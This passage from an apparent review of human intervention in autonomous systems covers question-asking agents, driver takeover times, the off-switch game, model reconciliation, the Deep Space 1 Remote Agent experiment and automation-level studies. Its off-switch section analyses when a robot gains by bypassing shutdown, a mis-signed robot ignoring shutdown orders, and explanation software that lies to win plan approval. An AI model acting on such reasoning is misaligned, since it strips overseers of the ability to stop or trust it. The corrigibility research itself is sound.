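Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested this on software agents that had to choose between questioning a user and acting. One task mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With a small penalty per question, agents that calculated the value of each question scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for agents using the best fixed confidence threshold. Across four kinds of task, calculating the value of questions matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The calculation used the language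 model's own probability estimates, so a badly calibrated model could still ask too few or too many questions.

Operators often get more than one attempt at fixing a problem. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) covers devices such as printers, whose parts a person can check one at a time. If exactly one part is faulty, the cheapest order is to divide each part's probability of being faulty by the cost of checking it, and check the parts from highest to lowest. A part with a 20% chance of being faulty that costs $5 to check comes before one with a 60% chance that costs $30. The method then compares this sequence with one that begins with an observation, such as whether the computer can print locally. It assumes that the cost of a step doesn't depend on what the person has already tried, which would not hold for a robot that has just driven into a crate.

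Looking only one question ahead keeps the computation manageable, but it can undervalue questions that are more useful in combination. In the warehouse, a single query with 60% accuracy is worth nothing, but two independent ones are together worth about $3, because if both indicate a faulty sensor, the probability of a fault reaches 84% and recalibrating becomes the best choice.

### What delay costs

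A fixed penalty per minute of delay is often too simple, because delay can make one intervention much worse and leave another unchanged. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, therefore make the value of each outcome depend on the action, the fault and the time at which the operator acts. They worked on software for the engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines from Mission Control in Houston. It went into service in 1993. It listed possible faults, including faulty sensors, by probability and ranked the available actions by expected value.

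Reading also takes time, so showing more data can do harm even when the data are already available. Horvitz and Barry calculate which action an expert would choose with and without an extra item on the screen. They compare the two actions using all the data the computer has, then subtract the harm caused by the extra reading time. An item that would not change the action has no value. For example, a graph of the robot's wheel speeds is no use to an operator who would abort the warehouse job whatever the graph showed. Experts and trainees were enthusiastic about the displays, but Horvitz and Barry give no measurements of whether the displays improved decisions.

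Finding out more also takes up the operator's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) looks at several tasks that share one human. An agent that searches for a missing fact itself leaves the person free to help with other tasks, while one that asks may be able to do other work until the answer comes. An operator with ten robots should likewise consider what happens to the other nine during a long diagnosis.

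### How long drivers need

The best evidence on how long people take to re-engage with an automated system comes from studies of cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports their overall mean as 2.72 seconds, with individual averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. A handheld device or a visual task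 slowed them down. Age had no consistent effect.

The times vary partly because drivers chose how long to take. The longest average comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. EE World Online reports another study without urgency, in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

A fast response does not show that the driver understands the traffic. Liang and colleagues count a takeover from the first conscious input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees, and a driver can do that before looking in a mirror. To measure awareness directly, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated motorway scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and mark which were faster or slower than their own. Accuracy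 about the layout stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but accuracy about speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

The following times include those results and earlier findings that Lu and colleagues cite. They come from different experiments, so they do not form a timeline for any one driver.

| What the driver has achieved | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Looked up from another task | 0.5 seconds |
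| Put hands on the wheel | 1.5 seconds |
| Checked the mirrors | 3 seconds |
| Grasped the layout of the traffic | 7 to 12 seconds |
| Become as good at spotting a hidden pedestrian hazard as someone already driving | At least 8 seconds |
| Judged the relative speeds of other cars | 20 seconds or more |
| Fully stabilised control of the car | Up to 20 to 40 seconds |

At 28 metres a second, the speed in Lu's videos, a car covers 42 metres before the driver's hands are on the wheel and 560 metres before the driver has a good idea of how fast the other cars are going. The participants were 20 to 31 years old and watched each scene attentively from the start, so a driver looking up from a film might need longer. But safe driving may not require reconstructing the position of every car from memory.

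Even regaining physical control takes time after a driver first responds. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports 540 simulated takeovers, in which drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The longest time to regain control after pressing the button was 21.2 seconds.

Designers have often allowed less time than this. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier review of 25 studies in which drivers had an average of 6.37 seconds to take over. According to another review, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to a third, 10 seconds is adequate. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7. In another experiment it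 cites, drivers' situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds.

Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers slightly more time than they need to take over improves results, but giving them too much makes results worse, partly because drivers become less alert or mistake an early request for a false alarm. They recommend predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin. Designing for the average driver would give many people too little time, because a minority take far longer than the rest.

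According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, British guidelines expect remote operators to match the awareness and response time of a safety driver in the car. But a remote operator who has just switched to a vehicle's cameras has to build that awareness from nothing.

### Pausing to buy time

A pause is useful when it reduces the cost of delay. Suppose the warehouse robot keeps trying to push forward while the operator investigates, which costs $5 a minute in motor wear. A ten-minute query would then cost $50, more than the $28 it is worth. If pausing the robot reduces the cost to $1 a minute for the blocked aisle, the same query costs $10 and is worth running.

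Some cars stop if the driver does not respond. In the simulator described in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, drivers could sleep during the automated trip. The car gave them 30 seconds to take over, sounding a tone every five seconds, and stopped if they did not.

Pausing fails when stopping would itself cause serious harm. If a Shuttle engine developed a problem during a critical burn, continuing could destroy the engine or the whole spacecraft. Stopping before the Shuttle reached its target speed could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or make them miss a crucial chance to re-enter the atmosphere. The engineers could also redirect fuel to other engines, but they had to choose quickly because each option was getting better or worse as time passed.

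A pause also fails when the damage continues after the system stops. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut itself down within seconds, but the cooling water kept escaping. Sometimes a pause hides the evidence, as when a wheel slips only while the robot is moving. And if no further information is coming, an operator who pauses will face the same choice later with less time left.

### The off-switch game

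An autonomous system that can block an intervention has a similar choice between acting at once and waiting for a person to decide. A system that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to keep itself running even if nobody programmed it to value survival, because it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when such a system would do better to leave its off switch enabled.

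In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. U may be negative. The robot's aim is to benefit the person, but it does not know U. It can take the action immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either permits the action or switches the robot off. A person who knows U and chooses rationally permits the action only when U is at least 0, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This can never be less than the better of the robot's other two options:

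E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If the robot decides for itself, it has to make one choice for both good and bad cases, but if it waits, the person can choose differently in each. Waiting is therefore strictly better than the robot's other options if it considers both cases possible.

Suppose the robot assigns an 80% probability to the action being worth +40 and a 20% probability to its being worth −60. Acting immediately is worth 32 − 12 = 20 on average. If the robot waits, the person blocks the action when it would be harmful, and the average rises to 32, a gain of 12. The robot would gain nothing by waiting if it were already certain of the action's value, U.

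Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of information, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive. The important difference is that the robot has to accept the decision, so waiting can leave it worse off if the person is a bad decision-maker. A free query never has a negative value for the warehouse operator, who can ignore an unreliable answer.

If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time in either case, the gain in this example falls from 12 to 7.6. At 20% it is 3.2, and above about 27% the robot does better by acting without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic pattern, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The person permits the action with probability

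π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β is close to 0 for a nearly perfect judge and very large for someone who might as well toss a coin. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

G = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction).

The slope π′ measures how strongly the person's permission depends on U. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of having a person whose choices follow U, and the second is what the robot would lose if someone pressed the switch at random. A confident robot supervised by an erratic person therefore gains by bypassing the switch. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school alone should not let the child switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accounts for this in its definition, which requires a system to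 accept shutdown only in specified circumstances.

A robot has a stronger reason to wait when it is more uncertain about what people want, but designers cannot simply maximize that uncertainty. A robot with no idea of people's preferences could be switched off safely but would have no other use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

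Their result also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. They point out that the robot might otherwise disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide. Asking must not make the outcome worse either. In the example above, the robot would gain nothing by waiting if the delay reduced the value of the outcome by 12 or more.

### When the system's model is wrong

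The main objection is that people most need an off switch when the game's assumptions are false. The robot in the game defers because it is trying to benefit the person and has a sound estimate of how to do so. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that getting a system to pursue a person's interests is a difficult open problem.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a single programming error can make a robot ignore an order to shut down. In one example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person overseeing it knows which. In 10% of robots, a programmer has put a plus sign where there should be a minus, so the −50 appears as +54. Uncertainty does not help such a robot, because both values it considers possible, 2 and 54, are better than 1. It takes the risky action and ignores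 the shutdown order because it calculates that shutting down would be a mistake. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the robot can gain in the rest.

Carey's alternative is to hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, so that it depends on one small, carefully checked piece of software instead of the robot's whole model of human preferences. The person then orders the safe action and shuts down any robot that does something else, for an average of 0.9. But this protection fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, as the faulty robot does by taking a detour in another version of the game. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes making shutdown requirements a separate set of objectives that rank strictly above the task, so that no reward for the task can outweigh them.

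A later paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), drops the assumption that the person knows everything the system knows. In one example, a software assistant has code that will delete a user's unwanted files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is installed, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

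| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version installed | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| New version installed | −1, because the code fails harmlessly | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse when the version is old and agree when it is new, which is worth 1 on average. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. This is true even though the user is perfectly rational and the user and the assistant want the same outcome.

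Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the user knows only the first digit of the version number. If the user knows the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Letting the assistant tell the user somewhat more may have the same effect. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always asking is one of the best policies.

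In this model, the assistant asks less often only when that benefits both parties, so asking less does no harm. But an assistant with Carey's sign error would make the same calculation with the wrong values, and the user would have fewer chances to stop it.

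## Building understanding over several rounds

In the off-switch models, the person receives at most one message and gives one answer. Real operators can usually ask again, and they often need to. Suppose the operator of the stalled survey vehicle has learned that the shipping lane is in its way and knows the lane is closed to traffic today. Before lifting the ban, the operator asks whether the vehicle could then finish, and learns that it could reach the second patch but would fall below its battery reserve. The operator now knows that the actual choice is between lowering the reserve and giving up part of the survey.

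The operator could not have asked about the battery at the start, because it mattered only if the lane was open. A first report that covered every such possibility would have been too long to read. For the same reason, operators cannot always calculate in advance how useful another question will be. The calculation requires a list of possible causes, and an answer may reveal a cause that was not on the list.

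### Following one answer to the next

In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff proposes a design for software that supports this kind of exchange. In the paper's example, an investigator wants to know why a self-driving car hit a pedestrian.

Three parts of the car's software make decisions. The first handles sensing and continuous control, including recognising obstacles and managing speed. The second applies rules for common situations, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. The third is a planner for unusual situations. It prioritises avoiding harm to pedestrians, then damage to occupied vehicles, then damage to empty vehicles and property.

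Each part has its own explainer, because a rule and an image classifier need different kinds of explanation. Each part also has a "black box" that records the facts behind its decisions. The investigator sees a single interface, which passes questions to the explainers.

The investigator asks why the car didn't stop. The interface responds that another car was close behind and that no alternative manoeuvre was possible. The investigator can select either half of this answer and question it separately, which Winikoff calls being decomposable. The investigator selects the second half.

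Winikoff gives only the beginning and end of the conversation, but describes how the system's three parts could reach such a decision. The sensing software detects an obstacle, rejects stopping because of the car behind, and invokes the rules. The rules exclude a lane change and invoke the planner, which selects slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option.

This is a strange decision for a planner that prioritises pedestrians, so the investigator would ask about it. The planner had not recorded the obstacle as a person. That information came from the image-processing software, and the planner's answer includes a reference to the software, so the interface can send the next question there. The investigator then learns that the software did not recognise the pedestrian as a human because they were carrying packages.

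All the answers were true, but they pointed to different remedies. After the first answer, an engineer might make the car brake harder when there is traffic behind it. This would cause more rear-end collisions and leave the real fault in place. After the last answer, the engineer would work on the image software.

The interface also records what the operator already knows and leaves that out of its answers. This saves time as long as the record is right. If a second operator takes over at the same screen, the interface may leave out information the new operator needs.

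Questions about what the car did not do are harder to answer. If the investigator asks why the car didn't swerve onto the verge, the black boxes may have no record of that option because no part of the software considered it. Winikoff suggests also recording possible alternatives, or letting an explainer rerun its part of the software to see what else it might have done. Both are still research problems. An operator with a stalled vehicle may also have only minutes to ask questions, while an investigator has days.

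### Correcting the operator's model

Sometimes a question rests on a mistaken idea, and the most useful answer corrects it. Winikoff mentions telling a user that an action has a precondition they didn't know about, which explains why the system first did something that looked pointless. In 2017, Tathagata Chakraborti, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues turned this kind of answer into a general method called model reconciliation. It searches for the smallest correction to the person's model needed for the system's plan to make sense, whereas contrastive replanning shows how a different plan would compare under the system's model.

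Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan according to M. The system has model S and the operator has model O. The plan π is the cheapest under S but looks wasteful or impossible under O. A complete explanation is a set of corrections E, each of which replaces something in O with what S contains, such that

C(π, O + E) = C\*(O + E).

After these corrections, the operator cannot find a better plan than the system's. The best explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this. The operator may still be wrong about many things that don't affect this plan.

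Suppose the survey vehicle plans to surface on its way to the second patch, which adds 12 minutes to a 40-minute trip. The operator thinks this wastes time and is about to delete the step. The operator's model differs from the vehicle's in three places.

| | Vehicle's model | Operator's model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a survey | Needs a position fix less than an hour old | Needs no recent fix |
| Receiver for a seabed beacon, which can also give a fix | Fitted | Not fitted |
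| Location of the beacon | A 20-minute detour | At the second patch |

One correction is enough because, once the operator knows that the survey needs a recent fix, surfacing looks like the only way to get one. The software therefore mentions only the rule about fixes, not the beacon. Without this correction, the operator would have deleted the step, and the vehicle would have reached the patch unable to start work.

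Later, an engineer tells the operator that the vehicle does have a receiver. This is true, but it makes surfacing look foolish again, since the operator still thinks the beacon is at the second patch. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if learning more of the system's model can never undo it. Here, a monotonic explanation has to include both the rule about fixes and the location of the beacon. This makes it longer, and the beacon's location will seem irrelevant to an operator who thinks the vehicle has no receiver.

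Finding the smallest set can take a lot of computation. With 20 differences between the models, there are more than a million possible sets, and testing each one means solving a planning problem. A more basic difficulty is that the software has to know what the operator believes. A record of earlier conversations helps, but it doesn't show what the operator has forgotten, misread or heard from a colleague. In 2018, Sarath Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati proposed working with a set of models that the person might have. The software can either give an explanation that works for all of them, which may include things the person already knows, or first ask a question to find out which model applies.

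The method also assumes the system's model is correct. If the operator knows about a fishing boat where the vehicle plans to surface, but the vehicle's records show clear water, the software will count the operator's belief about the boat as an error. An operator who accepts this correction will approve a dangerous plan. A practical system must therefore also let the operator correct the vehicle, as in the later version of the SAT model.

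### Rehearsing a mission

In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues planned a series of rounds for an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. They worked mostly at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions. A spacecraft flying past Triton cannot stop and wait for instructions if something goes wrong. Its software has to act on things that people on Earth do not yet know, such as whether a plume is erupting from the surface.

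On a conventional mission, the ground team sends a fixed sequence of commands, usually makes one prediction of the result, and compares it with the data that come back. An autonomous spacecraft may do many different things that all fit the team's wishes. Castano and colleagues therefore have the team develop its expectations in rounds before it sends anything:

1. Scientists and engineers state their goals and rank them.
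2. A quick simulation of the most likely case shows whether the goals are workable and how they affect the rest of the mission.
3. Thousands of detailed simulations vary the things that are uncertain, such as how long an activity takes or whether a camera fails.
4. The team looks at groups of similar outcomes, especially those close to the limits of power or storage, then changes its goals or constraints and runs the simulations again.

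When the team is satisfied, it sends the goals and the spacecraft makes its own plan. By then the team has tried several changes and seen what each would do, so it has a working model of how later changes to the goals would turn out.

When data return, the team looks for the group of predictions closest to what happened and examines the differences. The spacecraft cannot send everything its software used, so another program estimates the missing values. For example, if the spacecraft reports no plumes, there may have been none, the detector's threshold may have been too high, or someone may have set the camera's sensitivity wrongly. The program uses data from several observations to compare how likely these explanations are.

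Castano and colleagues tested the process with six people over three days. Two belonged to the project and four came from other JPL missions. They played scientists and engineers, using mock-up screens that a facilitator operated for them. On the first day, they learned of an unexpected new plume. Observing it would conflict with the existing plan, and it might have died down by the next flyby. They decided to photograph it only if the onboard detector found it was still there. In the simulated flyby, the spacecraft found and photographed the plume. The camera then reset, and the spacecraft photographed only the less important of the older targets.

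The participants generally completed their tasks, but they wanted some information earlier. The quick simulation led them to think the spacecraft could not make all three observations, so they debated which to give up. The detailed simulations later showed a 2% chance of making all three. One scientist pointed out that a real team might have spent a month arguing before finding this out. Castano and colleagues concluded that detailed simulations should start sooner, partly so the team can look for ways to make good outcomes more likely.

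Probabilities also changed the negotiations. Adding the new plume reduced the chance of one scientist's observation from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist felt that this had compromised the observation, although it was still likely to happen. The team now argued about how to rank observations rather than which to include, since nobody could be sure where the cut-off would fall. Some scientists found the numbers rather arbitrary because the models behind them described little-known parts of the solar system.

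Castano and colleagues report what participants said and did. They had no comparison group and did not test whether participants understood the spacecraft's decisions correctly. The plan was simple, and two of the participants already knew the scenario. The study helps identify gaps in the design, such as the late arrival of the 2% figure, but it can't show that teams would make better decisions with these tools.

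### The Deep Space 1 experiment

In May 1999, a team went through several rounds with an autonomous spacecraft that had a real fault. The spacecraft, NASA's Deep Space 1, was testing new technologies, including Remote Agent, a program that could control it for days at a time. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three main parts: a planner, an "executive" that turned plans into commands, and a program that diagnosed faults. The team gave Remote Agent goals, such as running the engine for at most 12 hours, and it worked out the details. The spacecraft was 122 million kilometres away, so a signal took about 13.5 minutes to get there and back.

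The designers had thought about intervention before launch. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, explain that people on the ground cannot know exactly what state the spacecraft will be in when a command arrives. Even a copy of its plan is not enough, because the executive settles some details as it goes along. The full design included several commands that handle this uncertainty differently:

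- An abort command makes the software drop its plan and put the spacecraft into a safe standby state. In its autonomous mode, the software then makes a new plan and carries on, so operators who want the spacecraft to stay in standby also have to change the mode.
- A real-time command takes effect at once, alongside whatever else the spacecraft is doing. The software does not check it for conflicts.
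- A diagnosis override tells the software that a device has failed or is working, whatever its own diagnosis.
- A new goal goes into a later plan and does not disturb the current one. If it arrives after the software has already requested the next plan, it misses that plan too, unless the operators force the software to plan again.

Aborting puts the spacecraft into a known state but can mean losing important mission activities. Supplying information is less disruptive, but it gives the operators less control.

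The test flight used only part of this design. It also had what the team called a safety net, a single command that disabled Remote Agent completely. Either the ground team or the spacecraft's own fault protection could send it. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, the managing software would first cut Remote Agent off from the other flight software and then stop it. This helped persuade the mission's managers that they could easily get control back.

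At 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May, the team received confirmation that the test had begun. Soon afterwards, a graph of the planner's progress began to differ from that of the previous day's ground test. The team saw no reason for the difference, since as far as they knew, conditions in the two cases were practically identical. The planner still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the spacecraft and the ground copy had different files of asteroids to photograph, so the two planners had been solving slightly different problems.

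At 7 a.m. on Tuesday, Remote Agent had started the engine but had not sent the command to shut it down. The team knew from the spacecraft's messages that Remote Agent was still running and the spacecraft was healthy. The team could also rule out an aborted plan or a failure to send just one command. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan altogether, and nobody knew why.

The team could have used the safety net immediately, without any diagnosis. But this might have erased the state of the stuck program, which was the best evidence of what had gone wrong. The spacecraft was in no danger, so waiting carried little risk. Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, reports in his public diary, *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (1999), that the team sent several commands to learn more about the software before doing anything that might change it. Some of the results provided clues to the cause.

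SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of a JPL statement, gives 4:10 p.m. as the time of the command that halted the experiment. The team had left the software running for more than nine hours after noticing the problem. The engine could shut down without the stuck executive because Remote Agent had issued a back-up shutdown command when it started the engine.

By late Tuesday afternoon, the team had found a timing bug. Two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, had to exchange information. The code lacked a "critical section", a stretch that one thread can finish without interference from the other. If the threads reached this point in the wrong order, each waited for the other forever. The team now knew that the fault was in the executive's code, not in the goals or the engine.

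The 1999 JPL press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* credits Remote Agent itself with providing all the clues. In the more technical account by Bernard and colleagues, people found the bug by reading the software's messages and sending it further commands.

**Wednesday.** The experiment had met about 70% of its objectives before it stopped. Overnight, the team spent about ten hours designing a six-hour run to cover the rest, writing a fix for the bug, and testing both on the ground. The mission's managers accepted the new run but refused the fix because it had not had enough testing. They preferred to keep a bug they understood rather than risk unknown side effects from the fix. Rayman wrote in his log that evening that the team still had to analyse how likely the bug was to interfere with a second run. The following Sunday, he reported that the analysis had found the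 risk acceptable.

The team thought the bug was very unlikely to recur because it had never appeared in ground tests, for which JPL mentions about 3,000 runs. If flight were just like those tests, this would suggest a chance of at most about 1 in 1,000 per run. But the bug had appeared on the first flight, which is evidence that flight was different. Suppose the team had been 90% sure beforehand that flight would be like the ground, with a 1 in 3,000 chance of the bug, and had given the other 10% to the possibility of a 1 in 4 chance per flight. After seeing the bug on the first flight, the team should have been about 99% sure of the second possibility.

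A better reason to go ahead was that if the fault recurred, the team would at worst lose part of an experiment. The team knew what the fault would look like and could end the run with a single command. The spacecraft had already come through the fault once without harm. The team also had a tested procedure for meeting most of the remaining objectives if the bug came back.

On Friday 21 May, the bug did not recur during the six-hour run, and Remote Agent handled three simulated failures correctly. But when it tried to start the engine, a message confirming one of the preparatory steps never reached it. Its record no longer matched the engine's real state, and it sent the engine no more commands. The team quickly saw that a status message had been lost, but still had not found out why when Bernard and colleagues wrote their report in 2000. The mismatch was harmless, and the experiment met its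 remaining objectives. The team could leave the fault unexplained because the engine had passed its test earlier in the week.

### Talking to a vehicle

The people who diagnosed Remote Agent had built it, so they could make sense of its raw messages, but most operators need more help. Helen Hastie, David Robb, Francisco Chiyah Garcia and colleagues developed MIRIAM, a chat interface for operators of underwater vehicles. Operators can use it alongside the usual map and status display to ask about a vehicle's condition, faults or mission progress, and to set reminders. In a study they reported in 2018, combining chat with the visual display helped people maintain situation awareness, whatever their style of thinking.

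In related work the same year, the group looked at how much an explanation should contain. They asked an expert to talk through the reasons for a vehicle's behaviour and built a model from the answers, which let the software offer one reason or several, in more or less detail. In an online study with operators, the best explanations gave several possible reasons, each in few words. For the stalled survey vehicle, this would mean a short answer such as "getting a position fix, or caught on something". Listing both also keeps the less likely cause in the operator's mind in case the routine one turns out to be wrong.

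The group followed this in 2019 with a detailed study of twelve marine scientists and engineers using a prototype. It produced nine design recommendations on what information such an interface should give and how. Like the Castano study, it was qualitative, so it is a better guide to what operators want than to whether they would intervene more successfully.

Language models can answer questions that the designers did not foresee, and can use earlier parts of the conversation to interpret a follow-up such as "and before that?" In 2023, Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song presented REFLECT, which summarises what a robot has seen, heard and done. A language model uses the summary to explain a failure, and planning software uses the explanation to correct the failure. In 2024, David Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues built software that searches a robot's logs for entries that seem relevant to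 a question and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer. They assessed the answers with a questionnaire for technical users.

Such ratings show whether an explanation seems good to readers, who may be unable to tell whether it is true. Suppose the survey vehicle has caught on a rope and the operator asks why it is not moving. The software retrieves a log entry from an earlier position fix, and the model generates a clear, friendly reply that the vehicle is getting a routine fix. Follow-up questions may make this worse. The operator asks how long a fix takes and whether the battery will last, and gets sensible answers to both. These answers seem to support the first one, although all three depend on the same wrong log entry.

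Experiments on language models in general suggest that people are easily misled in this way. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. The overestimate shrank when the wording reflected the model's own confidence. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI system. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves.

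Software can also give misleading explanations because of the goal its designers set. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that model reconciliation can produce lies if designers drop the requirement that the corrections be true. A false correction is sometimes shorter than any true one, and software designed only to get its plan accepted would use it.

The Remote Agent team had a similar problem with its own displays. ExecView drew the plan as a coloured timeline that showed which activities were finished, under way or overdue. Its designers had not allowed for missing messages, so when some failed to arrive during the flight, it showed the wrong state for parts of the plan. A plainer tool, PacketView, listed the messages in order and marked each gap with a line in a different colour. Bernard and colleagues found that only the tools that presented data in the most obvious way were of much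 value. A chat interface could mark gaps too, for example with a note that nothing has arrived from the survey vehicle for eight minutes and that the answer describes the situation before then.

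## Experiments on whether informed operators intervene better

The Remote Agent team learned which of its displays were useful by relying on them during a single mission. Experiments can compare many operators on the same problem while varying their displays or the amount of automation. To show that better-informed operators intervene better, researchers have to measure what each operator knew separately from how well they acted.

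### Measuring what operators know

Endsley's SAGAT technique freezes a simulation and asks the operator questions, which can show whether their perception, comprehension or projection is weak. But the screen is blank during the questions, so the technique partly tests memory. An operator who has forgotten the survey vehicle's depth but could find it on the display in a second gets the same score as one who doesn't know the display shows it. The questions may also teach operators what to watch for next time, and the technique can't be used during real missions because they can't be frozen.

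Researchers can instead question the operator while the simulation runs and the displays stay visible, and time the answers. Operators can then do well by knowing where to find the information. The questions also add to the operator's work, and a slow answer may only mean that the operator was busy.

Self-rating is easier to administer and works on real missions. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate their own understanding of a situation and the demands it made on their attention. But people can't report what they don't know they missed. The operator who never opened the second page of the display, and was sure that a rope had caught the vehicle, would probably rate their own understanding highly. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe an experiment in which a more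 informative display improved SAGAT scores but not SART ratings. They suggest that SART may measure confidence in one's awareness more than awareness itself.

Finally, researchers can infer awareness from behaviour, such as whether the operator opens the right page or catches a bad recommendation. This doesn't interrupt the operator, but people sometimes do the right thing without understanding why, as the crew at Three Mile Island may have done when they closed the backup valve. An experiment that measures awareness by good decisions also can't test whether awareness leads to them.

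### Taking over when the automation fails

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. They compared five arrangements, from fully manual to fully automatic. The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who had left more of the work to the system had lower awareness and took longer to decide after it failed. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people had gone from actively working on information to passively receiving it. Giving people more control over the decisions reduced the loss of awareness.

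The experiment does not show whether low awareness made people slow, because those who had relied on the expert system also had less recent practice making decisions. That lack of practice could have slowed them even if they had understood the situation.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had more authority, or if it took over later stages of the work. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is +1 if an outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

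| Outcome | Experiments that measured it | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but worse recovery and lower awareness. Wickens had named this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

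Of the eleven experiments that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect, and two found an improvement. One of the two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which Endsley wrote with David Kaber. The awareness figure includes some indirect evidence, because the analysis counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of lost awareness. Critics say accident reports rely on circular reasoning, and the same objection could apply here.

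The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the tau for recovery was −0.90, but only two of the six appear to have measured recovery, so the figure is suggestive at best. It fits Endsley and Kiris's finding, since people who still choose the action have to keep working out what the information means.

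### Fault management in simulated life support

In several of these experiments, people operated a simulated spacecraft life-support system, a task similar to the supervision that Schreckenghost and colleagues described. In 2002, Bernd Lorenz and colleagues gave operators of a simulated cabin-air system one of three fault-management aids. The simplest guided them through finding the fault. The second diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The most automated also carried out the repair unless the operator vetoed it. In a tenth of the trials, the aid failed completely.

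All the aids made diagnosis faster and more accurate while they were available. When they failed, operators who had been using the second aid slowed down more than those who had been using the most automated one. Lorenz and colleagues looked at which readings operators had checked and found that those whose aid carried out the repairs had used the time saved to examine the fault, so they understood the system better when they had to manage alone.

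Ten years later, Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch ran a similar comparison and found the opposite. Operators had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated aid. What operators learn evidently depends on the degree of automation, on what they do with the time they save, and on whether the display makes the system's condition easy to check.

### The dispute over professional operators

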